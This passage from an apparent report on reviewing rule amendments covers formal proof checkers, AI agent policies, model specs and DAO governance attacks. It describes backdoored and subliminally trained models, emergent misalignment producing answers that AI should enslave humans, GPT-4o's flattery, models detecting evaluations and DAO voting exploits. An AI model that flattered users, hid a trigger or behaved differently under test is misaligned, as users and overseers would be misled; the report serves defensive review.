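The witness now has to be a whole system with probabilities attached to its runs, because a single run with one unanswered alarm is compatible with a limit of 1 in 1,000. In this example, reviewers can still prove that the new rule is weaker without estimating any probabilities. Every failure under the new rule is also a failure under the old one, so no system can fail more often under the new rule.

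Other amendments loosen a rule in one respect and tighten it in another. For example, an amendment might change a limit from "at most 1 in 1,000 alarms unanswered after five steps" to "at most 1 in 5,000 unanswered after ten". A controller that always takes seven steps to answer breaks the old rule and meets the new one. A controller that answers most alarms at once but never answers 1 in 2,000 does the reverse. To judge this amendment, members need to know which kind of controller they are likely to get, which depends on the world model.

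Units and baselines also need checking. If an amendment changes a limit on the chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 per year to 1 in 1,000 per day, the permitted chance of at least one failure in a year rises to about 31%, assuming the days are independent. Ammann also mentions limits relative to what would happen if the AI system did nothing. Under such a limit, redefining "nothing" from "staff run the machine" to "the machine runs unattended" would raise the permitted risk without changing the number in the rule.

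### Expand the definitions before comparing

An amendment can change what the alarm rule requires without editing the rule, by redefining one of its words. Suppose the rule requires `shutdown` after an alarm, and another file defines `shutdown` as "the motors have no power". A proposer changes this definition to "the motors have no power or the controller is in standby". A tool that treats `shutdown` as a single signal would find the old and new rules equivalent. If the reviewer first replaces the word with its definition in each version, the tool can return a run that only the new version allows, in which the alarm sounds, the controller enters standby and the motors keep turning.

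Definitions often rely on other definitions, so the reviewer has to keep expanding them until only basic signals remain. If a neural network defines a concept, the reviewer can at least record the network's hash and treat any change to it as an amendment.

Tools for checking proofs in Lean, the language that EquiVM's proofs use, address a closely related problem. Someone who can't prove an agreed statement might change a definition and prove a different statement that looks the same. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks if a proof may be malicious, a category in which it includes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. Three tools do most of this work:

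| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| lean4checker | Reads the stored proofs and runs them through Lean's proof checker again, which catches theorems that someone inserted without a check |
| SafeVerify | Compares a submission with a target file, and confirms that it fills in the target's theorems and definitions using only Lean's three standard axioms |
| comparator | Builds the submission in an isolated environment, confirms that its statements and every definition they use match the agreed file, and allows only listed axioms |

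Comparator can also run several independently written proof checkers, so an error in one of them isn't enough to let a false proof through.

A user of SafeVerify told the Lean community (2025) that some AI-written solutions compiled with no visible gaps but failed its check. Another participant wondered how often the tool rejects correct proofs over trivial differences between files, so a failure doesn't prove cheating. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a public leaderboard for AI mathematics uses SafeVerify to check some submissions.

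In the factory example, someone might add an axiom that staff always clear the maintenance flag, then use it to prove that the controller always shuts down. Comparator would reject the proof because the axiom isn't on the permitted list. It would also reject a proof that used the standby definition of `shutdown` if the agreed file used the original one.

But someone has to write the agreed file, and the tools treat it as correct. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. An amendment changes the agreed file itself, so if members accept the maintenance exception, comparator will enforce the weaker rule as strictly as it enforced the old one.

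Reviewers can use the same tools on the amendment by writing a claim about how the two rules differ into the agreed file and asking the proposer to prove it. For example, they could claim that the new rule permits an unanswered alarm only if maintenance ends within 60 steps. The proposer couldn't prove this, because the run in which nobody clears the flag is a counterexample. A claim that the rules agree on every run in which the flag is never set would be less useful. It is true, but the rules differ only on runs in which the flag is set.

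### AgentCore Policy, a running system

*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced on 3 March 2026 that AWS had launched a commercial service for applying formal rules to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a program that issues refunds. The service puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks each request against rules written in Cedar and refuses any request that no rule permits. Because the rules are outside the agent, a confused or manipulated agent can't override them.

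AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a service that checks rules at two points. An administrator can describe a rule in English, and a language model translates it into Cedar. The service then confirms that the rule refers to real tools and inputs, and looks for logical errors, such as a refund rule that applies only to customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum", which is impossible. When the administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, the service analyses the whole set together and refuses to attach it if it finds such errors.

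These checks find nonsensical rules, but they can miss a rule that makes sense and is still wrong. If the language model wrote "Gold" where the administrator had asked for "Platinum", the rule could pass because it would refer to a real customer tier and permit some requests but not others. The checks also don't include a full vacuity check, which would need a model of what the agent and its customers do.

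In an AWS example of comparing an old rule with a new one, the old rule permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include a limited-edition product. The amendment changes the exception to "unless they include a limited-edition product and the quantity exceeds 200". The new rule also permits discounts on limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, so Cedar's analysis reports it as "More permissive", although the added condition makes it look stricter. AWS offers this comparison as a separate open-source tool and doesn't describe the service as running it on every change, so an organisation that wants it for each amendment should set it up itself.

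**Rules about sequences of actions.** AgentCore also accepts rules in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can refer to an agent's earlier actions. Cedar's analysis doesn't cover these conditions, and they are easy to get wrong. Each rule has to specify whether it applies to earlier requests or to earlier responses, which the service records only after an action succeeds. In an example InfoQ reports, transfers are limited to $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third.

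In other rules, "request" is the wrong choice. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes a rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. If the rule matched requests, each new request would count as a recent transfer and block itself, so the agent could never transfer anything. An amendment that swaps the two words may therefore loosen one rule and disable the activity that another was meant to regulate, and reviewers would have no automatic comparison to detect either change.

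An organisation can try a new rule without enforcing it. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a mode in which the service only records the decision the rule would have produced. This is a good way to catch the self-blocking transfer rule, but it tests the rule only on the requests that agents happen to make during the trial.

When one of these rules changes, AWS also ends all open sessions that depend on such rules, and new sessions start with an empty history. An agent that had nearly used up its spending limit would get the full amount again, even if the amendment concerned something else. AWS warns that callers can also reset these limits by starting a new session, so an organisation shouldn't rely on them to stop a determined caller.

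AgentCore could not fully enforce even the old alarm rule, because it can refuse a request but can't make an agent shut a machine down. The nearest equivalent would be to refuse every other action after an alarm until the machine had been shut down. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add support in Dogwood for rules about what must eventually happen.

Neither AWS's accounts nor Roy and Huang report a trial on an amendment that people disputed or that someone wrote to mislead reviewers. The two projects below don't either, as they are still only planned. On this evidence, nobody has yet tested these checks on a contested amendment to an AI specification.

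### Version control in the Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. By May 2026 the programme had allocated all its funding for tools but still had some left for applications.

ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop AI models for this kind of verification, but decided that ordinary progress in AI would soon supply most of what it needed. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. It moved the £18 million to tools for writing, storing and checking specifications and proofs. Ammann says the programme also stopped focusing on an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards, because such an agreement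 had become less likely.

Some of the planned tools would help with amendments. The database would store specifications as structured objects instead of text, and let people create separate versions and merge them. If two changes conflicted, it would identify the constraint they violated. It could also reject a change that lacked a required proof. Other tools would help people audit specifications by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

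The May 2026 plan presents these as aims, and it doesn't mention a tool for listing the runs that two versions of a specification treat differently. Structured storage would show that someone had added "and not maintenance" to the alarm rule, but not that the machine could then ignore alarms forever. The option to require proofs could fill this gap, but each organisation would have to decide for itself whether to make proposers prove a statement of the intended change.

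### Updating the rules on AI chips

ARIA also commissioned a set of reports on building rules into the hardware that trains and runs AI. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors its use. Countries could use these devices, called flexHEGs, to check that others were keeping an agreement, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. The second processor could also enforce the agreement by blocking forbidden work. Nobody has built the full system, and according to the reports, early versions would probably be less secure and limited to simpler rules.

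The rules would need updating as AI changed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) specifies that a device should accept an update only if enough named parties have approved it. Different kinds of update could need approval from different parties. An update could also change the rules for accepting later ones, so a single misdescribed amendment might let a smaller group approve every update after it.

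The original idea was to prevent this by having the rules restrict their own future versions. For example, no update could ever make a chip report its location to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues conclude that this is most likely infeasible, at least in early devices. Designers would need a formal language for the rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor". The language would have to be flexible enough for rules that nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to reason about. The software that enforced the restrictions could never change, so it would have to be almost perfect from the start. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that the people who set the rules would choose to limit themselves.

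That leaves approval by several rival countries as the main safeguard, and signatures show only who approved an update. Each country would still have to compare the old and new rules before signing. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could stop working unless they are updated regularly, such as every three months, which might leave little time for that comparison. The same updates could carry both security fixes and rule changes. A country that objected to a rule change might then have to choose between accepting it and losing the use of its chips.

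Petrie and colleagues suggest the best way to protect privacy is probably to use the devices only to verify what their owners have done, with no forced updates. If countries wanted enforceable rules, they could put security repairs and rule changes in separate updates, and require the broadest approval for any change to the list of parties who must approve future updates.

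## Review amendments to AI rules in plain language and to trained models

Most AI systems in use follow rules written in ordinary language. A company may put a rule in a public document that guides training, in a system prompt (instructions that a model receives before each conversation) or in the training data. A solver can list every request that two formal spending rules treat differently, but it can't do this for rules in prose, which have no exact meaning. Neither prose nor data fully determines what a model will do. Reviewers can read a change, but they have to run the system before and after it to learn its effect.

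Suppose a shop changes its support assistant's prompt from "Be concise" to "Be concise and reassuring". Nobody can tell from the two added words whether the assistant will just add a friendly phrase or start telling customers that late parcels are on their way when it has no information about them.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic publish and revise their rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that the source text would go on GitHub, a site that stores files along with their history, and that OpenAI planned to publish new versions there regularly. Anyone can therefore get a text diff of the published versions. The announcement also said that OpenAI would no longer write a blog post about every update.

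According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. The text usually describes behaviour that OpenAI hopes to reach within three months, so a revision's publication date isn't the date the models change. Training can also teach a model something that contradicts the text, or the right answers for the wrong reasons, so that it behaves differently in new situations.

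OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four recent revisions. The last column below suggests a test for one change in each.

| Revision | One of the changes | A test it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Renamed the top authority level from Platform to Root and ranked it above System, previously its equal | Conversations in which a system-level instruction conflicts with a root-level rule |
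| 27 October 2025 | Let models treat a tool's output as having implicit authority in some cases | Web pages and files containing instructions that the user wouldn't want the model to follow |
| 18 December 2025 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Whether the model mistakes adults for teenagers |
| 18 August 2026 | Removed guidance for models that predate reasoning | Whether any model still in use relied on it |

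The October change appeared under the heading "Clarified delegation", although it affects whose instructions an agent may follow. The notes also mention minor edits and clarifications without listing them, so a reader needs the diff to confirm that they are minor. The notes describe the changes to the text but don't measure their effects on a model.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* calls the document the final authority on how Claude should behave and says all other training and instructions should be consistent with it. Claude uses the constitution to write training data, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses. A reworded paragraph can therefore affect later models through many examples that no person wrote. For this reason, RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes a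 constitution as an input to training, not a statement of final behaviour.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, expect the document to change in important ways. Anthropic promised to keep an up-to-date version online, but it didn't promise a list of changes. The opening of the online version, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, matches the January text almost word for word, but later sections may differ. A reviewer who wants to be sure should save dated copies and compare them.

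A developer can also use rules before publishing them. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025. Anthropic had used the document in training but had not published it. Zac and Drake write in *Claude’s new constitution* that the January version kept almost all of that text and more than doubled its length. Outsiders had no official earlier text to compare it with.

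In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi wants Anthropic to commit to consulting Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model on every change, and to announcing any decision to override either of them. The announcements would record objections, which don't appear in a text diff. thezvi also expects future models to know about any change, because their training data will include the constitution and discussion of it. By the same reasoning, that data will include copies of deleted passages, so deleting a rule from the document may not fully remove its influence.

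### Grok's prompt in May and July 2025

A change to a system prompt takes effect as soon as someone deploys it. On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts and made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review.

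A reviewer would probably have caught this change at a glance, but xAI's system ran a prompt that no reviewer had approved. As with a DAO's payload, the remedy is to record the hash of the approved prompt and have the software load only a prompt that matches it.

Reading the instructions would have been less useful in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update that had reintroduced old instructions for 16 hours. Its staff tested the instructions and traced the behaviour to a few sentences. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, which might have worried a reviewer. Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect that in its reply, which sounds like ordinary style advice but encourages hateful replies to hateful posts.

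Text can also contain characters that don't appear on screen but that a coding assistant still reads in its rule files, so review software should display or reject these characters.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In the release notes, it described improvements to memory and problem-solving, and subtle changes to make the model more proactive. Users found that the updated model flattered them, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

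*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the mistake, reports that during the review the new version did well in automated tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and released it because the other results were good.

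OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together made the model more flattering. One added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. This seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The trial with real users had a related weakness, since people often like flattery.

The Model Spec had told models not to be sycophantic since February. The model's behaviour moved away from that rule while the text stayed the same, so a diff of the Spec would have shown no change. Reviewers of AI rules therefore have to treat a new training run as a possible amendment, even if no document changes.

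Smaller updates have had unintended effects too. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve response length, but automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content. In January 2026, OpenAI staff shortened two of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings and unintentionally shortened a third, "Extended". They restored it 25 days later. A reviewer who tested only the two settings that were supposed to change would have missed the change to the third.

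### Subliminal learning: a trait hidden in lists of numbers

Reading samples of new training data is a natural first step in reviewing it, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this can fail completely. They told a "teacher" model, a version of GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of them.

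The model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and over 60% of the time afterwards. Student models trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal showed no such increase.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly harmful and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to neutral questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Language models that examined the numbers could not reliably detect the trait.

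The effect depends on the student and teacher starting from the same or very similar weights, which are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A simple case shows why. Let *t* be a small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J(*x*) describe how the outputs for input *x* respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(*x*)*t*. If the student takes one small step *s* to reduce the squared difference between them:

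```
s      is proportional to   average of J(x)ᵀ J(x) t
s · t  is proportional to   average of |J(x) t|²,  which is never negative
```

The student's weights therefore don't move away from the teacher's, and normally move towards them, whatever the inputs are about, even if they have nothing to do with owls. The proof covers only one small step. Real training takes many steps and uses sampled words or digits, so the experiments are the main evidence that the effect occurs in practice.

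Cloud and colleagues found that the numbers usually had no such effect when the student came from a different model family. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced the transfer to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025). Hiding those tokens from the student mostly prevented the transfer, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

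Paraphrasing seems a reasonable precaution against accidental transfer, but a reviewer who suspects sabotage can't rely on cleaning the data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate attack, similar to accidental transfer, that worked across models and still succeeded when a different model paraphrased every example.

### Emergent misalignment: narrow training with broad effects

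The data looks harmless in subliminal learning, while in emergent misalignment a reader can see what is wrong with the data but would not expect training on it to damage the model's behavior so broadly.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example by arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

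In one comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Models trained on this version showed almost no misalignment. A scanner that checked only the code would have given both datasets the same result.

The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. These models gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent.

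Other groups have reproduced the main effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal pattern associated with toxic characters that became more active in the affected models. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

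The effect is much weaker in some models. Dickson (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, up from 0.07% before fine-tuning. Requiring answers in a structured data format roughly doubled the rate. So a reviewer can't assume that the 20% figure is typical or that a test in one format covers another.

The effects of well-meant rules might spread in the same way. Askell and colleagues worry that teaching Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this wouldn't benefit the person, could teach it that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. They give no experimental evidence for this, but it would be worth checking before adopting such a rule.

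### Run both versions and compare them

Since reading can miss so much, the main check is a behavioural comparison of the old and new versions:

1. Write down which behaviours should change, by roughly how much, and which should stay the same.
2. Choose scenarios. Include cases that the amendment is about, cases just outside it, and a large random sample of ordinary use.
3. Run both versions on the same inputs with the same tools and settings. Run the old version twice as well, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.
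4. Have people or software score the answers without knowing which version produced them.
5. Set aside the differences that the proposer predicted, and investigate the rest on new inputs.

Retesting in the last step matters because some differences arise by chance. If a reviewer tests 100 behaviours at the usual 5% significance threshold, about five will appear to have changed even if none has.

Small changes take many runs to detect. Suppose the old version wrongly refuses 2% of requests and the new one 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level, the reviewer needs about 3,800 runs of each version. With 200 runs of each, the expected number of wrong refusals is four for the old version and six for the new one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

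Now suppose the reviewer is looking for something that should never happen, such as the new version revealing a customer's address when the old one would not, and finds no case in 3,000 independent trials. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.001, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For a service with 10 million conversations a day:

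| Trials with no cases | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Cases a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The limit holds only if the scoring catches every case and the 3,000 inputs are separate. If the scoring misses half the cases, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If the reviewer runs 30 prompts 100 times each, the runs test those prompts thoroughly, but up to about 10% of other prompts could still cause the problem.

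Above all, the limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If a model misbehaves whenever it sees a hidden trigger, and the trigger appears in one input in a million, a random sample of 3,000 inputs has a 0.3% chance of including it. But an attacker who knows the trigger can use it as often as they like. The models that Betley and colleagues trained to react to a marker could easily pass a test of this size.

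A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Scenarios from real use, with private details removed, therefore make better tests than obviously artificial ones.

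In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios designed to cover as many statements in the Spec as possible with a few examples each. It is useful for finding neglected rules, but a few examples can't show that failures of any one rule are rare. OpenAI also cautions that the scores for older models partly reflect later policies. To separate changes in the model from changes in the Spec, a reviewer can score both models against the old Spec and then against the new one.

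*Character training side effects* describes a systematic way to look for unpredicted changes, which is to train models on different constitutions and score every model against every constitution. A model's score on its own constitution shows how well it learned that constitution. Its scores on the others show possible side effects, such as when training for one trait also raises or lowers another. Putting the constitution in a prompt had similar effects to training, with somewhat stronger side effects, so prompt changes need the same tests.

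### Finding differences that nobody thought to test

A fixed set of measurements would have missed GPT-4o's flattery, because it didn't include flattery. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to read pairs of answers from two models and suggest how the models differ in style or attitude. Other language models then test whether each suggested difference is consistent. A suggestion such as "the new version praises the user more" could have turned the expert testers' vague unease into something measurable.

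Researchers also compare what happens inside two models, which they call model diffing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which learns one shared list of internal patterns, or features, for both models. Features that only one model uses are good places to look for new behaviour. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken extended this method to models with different designs. Without saying in advance what to look for, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in two Chinese models and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted text in an OpenAI model.

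A simpler method works surprisingly well on narrow fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a model on the first few words of unrelated text, before and after fine-tuning, and subtracted the first set of internal signals from the second. When they amplified the difference and added it back into the model, the model produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. This worked on models with emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, among others. But mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. Someone who wanted to hide a change could do that easily, and companies often mix their data for innocent reasons.

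### A backdoor that no test can find

Better tests can't close the gap completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that someone who trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no practical test will detect. A backdoor lets its owner control the output by altering inputs in a secret way.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, and changes its answer if so. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such a signature. A reviewer who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference from the unaltered model, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Someone who could read the model's internals might still notice the signature check.

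The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows a standard procedure but secretly draws its random numbers from a skewed distribution. The proof assumes that a particular cryptographic problem is hard, and it covers specific simple kinds of model. It doesn't show that anyone can do this to a large language model with ordinary training.

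Later work extended the result to the type of network behind modern language models, but with a weaker guarantee. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, built backdoors that a reviewer can't activate even with all the weights, though the reviewer may still be able to tell that a backdoor exists.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Roughly, if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, a defender can calculate the answer for one input from the model's outputs on other, randomised inputs, so the trigger never reaches the model intact. This requires the correct answers to have a known structure, such as an approximately linear relationship, and nobody knows of such a structure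 for good behaviour in conversation.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who has to plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen input. It proves that an efficient defence exists for decision trees but, under a cryptographic assumption, not for general programs of practical size. Whether a model can be defended efficiently therefore depends partly on how simple it is, and simplicity also mattered for comparing formal rules.

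### What a reviewer can require

No examination of the finished model is enough against a determined trainer, so reviewers also need control over how people produce it. In an experiment that shows how much access helps, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

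A reviewer should therefore ask who or what produced each part of the data, with which model and prompt, and what filters the proposer applied. The generating model is especially important because of subliminal learning. If a model with a known fault produced the examples, and the new version starts from the same base model, the reviewer should reject the data even if it looks clean. The requests in the examples also affect what a model learns, as the insecure code for a security class showed, so the reviewer should check them as well as the answers.

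Reproducible training lets someone else confirm that the declared data and code produce the submitted weights. The proposer supplies hashes of the starting weights, the data and the program, and an independent party repeats the run. Exact repetition is hard because different chips round numbers differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, but only with small models, the larger having 117 million weights. Repeating the full training of a leading model would cost too much for almost any reviewer. But many amendments only fine-tune an existing model, and repeating a run on a few thousand examples, like the one that produced emergent misalignment, costs far less.

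The repeat run should not use random numbers that the proposer picked. If the proposer hid a backdoor in those numbers, as in the second construction by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, a faithful repeat would reproduce the backdoor. It is better to fix the data and code first, then take a starting value for the random numbers from a public source that nobody involved controls. This doesn't protect against poisoned data, which would have the same effect in both runs.

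Finally, a reviewer can require that the new version go to a small share of users first and that the old version be kept ready to restore. At 1% of a service with 10 million daily conversations, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would appear about 100 times on the first day. OpenAI caught the o4-mini problem through this kind of monitoring, though only after deployment. A small trial did not stop GPT-4o's flattery because OpenAI was measuring whether users liked the answers. Measurements during a staged release should therefore include complaints, expert impressions and the behaviours that the proposer said would not change.

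## Decide when the checks run and what a failed check does

A check only helps if someone can still act on the result, and the options narrow as a proposal moves forward.

| Stage | Checks to run | What can still stop the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Record code hashes, simulate, match each action to the description, test fixed limits and proofs | The contract can refuse it, or the proposer can correct it |
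| Vote | Read any new code, rerun the simulation | Members can vote against it |
| Timelock | Compare hashes and dependencies with the record, simulate together with other pending proposals | Someone with the power to cancel |
| Execution | Compare hashes, the expiry date and the resulting balances | Only conditions already programmed into the contract |

Code and circumstances can change between stages, so reviewers need to repeat the hash comparison and the simulation at each stage. A semantic diff or a proof usually stays valid because it concerns two fixed texts. But if another amendment takes effect first, the "old" rule in the comparison is no longer in force, and reviewers have to redo the diff or proof.

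### Late votes, cancellations and leftover approvals

Reviewers should finish well before voting closes, because an attacker may hold votes back until the end. In March 2026, someone spent about $1,800 on tokens of Moonwell, a lending project, and submitted a proposal called "Protocol Recovery Admin Migration", according to BingX's *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control*. According to DL News, a security firm warned that the attacker might have hidden wallets ready to vote in the last block. The firm advised the core team to use its emergency power, the Guardian, instead of relying on the vote.

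A timelock is of little use if nobody can cancel a proposal quickly. ENS had a two-day timelock, but cancelling a proposal required the same voting procedure as passing one. An attacker with enough votes to pass a malicious proposal could probably also defeat its cancellation. As a stopgap, ENS delegated 3.8 million tokens to a contract that can only vote against proposals.

MakerDAO has a more drastic option. ChainSecurity explains that in an extreme case, token holders can vote to let anyone cancel any scheduled action with Protego, the project's cancellation tool. This would stop an attack, but anyone could also block an honest repair while that permission was in place.

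Approved proposals can remain dangerous long after the vote. *How to Hack a DAO*, a study of Solana's standard DAO software by the security company Neodyme, describes a developer who proposes a $20,000 payment to themselves and builds the transaction so that it fails. After members approve it, the developer blames the failure on a mistyped address and gets a corrected copy approved. The developer then removes what made the original fail and collects both payments. An expiry date on every approval would prevent this.

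An ordinary simulation would miss the attack in another of Neodyme's examples. Three members and the treasury each hold 250 of a DAO's 1,000 tokens, and one member proposes to create 1,000 more for each of the four. A simulation of all four steps shows everyone keeping a 25% share. But if the proposer can run the steps separately, they can run only the one that creates their own tokens. They would then hold 1,250 of 2,000 tokens, or 62.5%, which is enough to pass a second proposal alone. The contract should make all the steps succeed or fail together. Otherwise, reviewers have to simulate each step by itself.

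### How monitoring saved Loot DAO's treasury

On 5 January 2024, someone proposed sending 477 ETH, worth about $1.2 million, from Loot DAO to their own address. BlockSec, whose monitoring software detected the proposal at 13:51 UTC, first tried to reach the project privately. It posted a public warning 56 minutes later, and by 15:42 it was working with Loot's core contributors.

The proposal needed at least 155 votes in favour and more votes for than against. Loot's contract counted the tokens each voter held but didn't lock them afterwards. An attacker could therefore borrow tokens, vote, return them, borrow different ones and vote again, all in one transaction in the last minute. BlockSec concluded that holders should vote as soon as possible. The community also proposed moving the money to a safer wallet, because the attacker could have tried again. The malicious proposal failed on 10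 January.

BlockSec sells the monitoring software, so it has a reason to present the case favourably, but the timeline is believable and the early warning gave members time to organise. The attack was also about the easiest kind to spot, because its payload was a plain transfer of the DAO's money.

Cai and colleagues list the Loot attack among those they found in executed proposals, but BlockSec reports that the proposal never passed. They estimate that the 69 malicious proposals they found put over 500 ETH at stake in total, so Loot's 477 ETH is probably most of it.

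### Ten reviews for each malicious proposal

The software that Cai and colleagues built flagged 671 proposals, of which 69 were clearly malicious, so reviewers using it would examine about ten flagged proposals for each malicious one they found. Generating five model answers cost $0.08 per proposal, or roughly $800 for all 10,190.

Reviewers' time would cost far more. If each review took half an hour at $100 an hour, the 671 reviews would take about 336 hours and cost about $34,000. The software also failed to simulate 1,092 proposals, which someone would have to check by hand. That brings the total to 1,763 reviews, or about 26 for each malicious proposal found.

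Proposers could do much of this work themselves. Many of the 475 careless proposals needed only another sentence or two in their descriptions. If every careless proposer corrected the description at submission, reviewers would have only the 69 malicious and 127 undecided proposals left, or about three reviews for each malicious proposal.

The total comes from 358 DAOs, so the average DAO would have had fewer than two flagged proposals in its whole history. A reviewer who sees so few cases won't get much practice, so DAOs have a good reason to share a reviewing service.

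Attackers can also bury a malicious proposal among junk ones, as happened at Synthetify. A contract can refuse empty payloads and require a deposit that spammers lose. Software can then simulate the remaining proposals and list first any that move money or change an owner.

### When to block and when to warn

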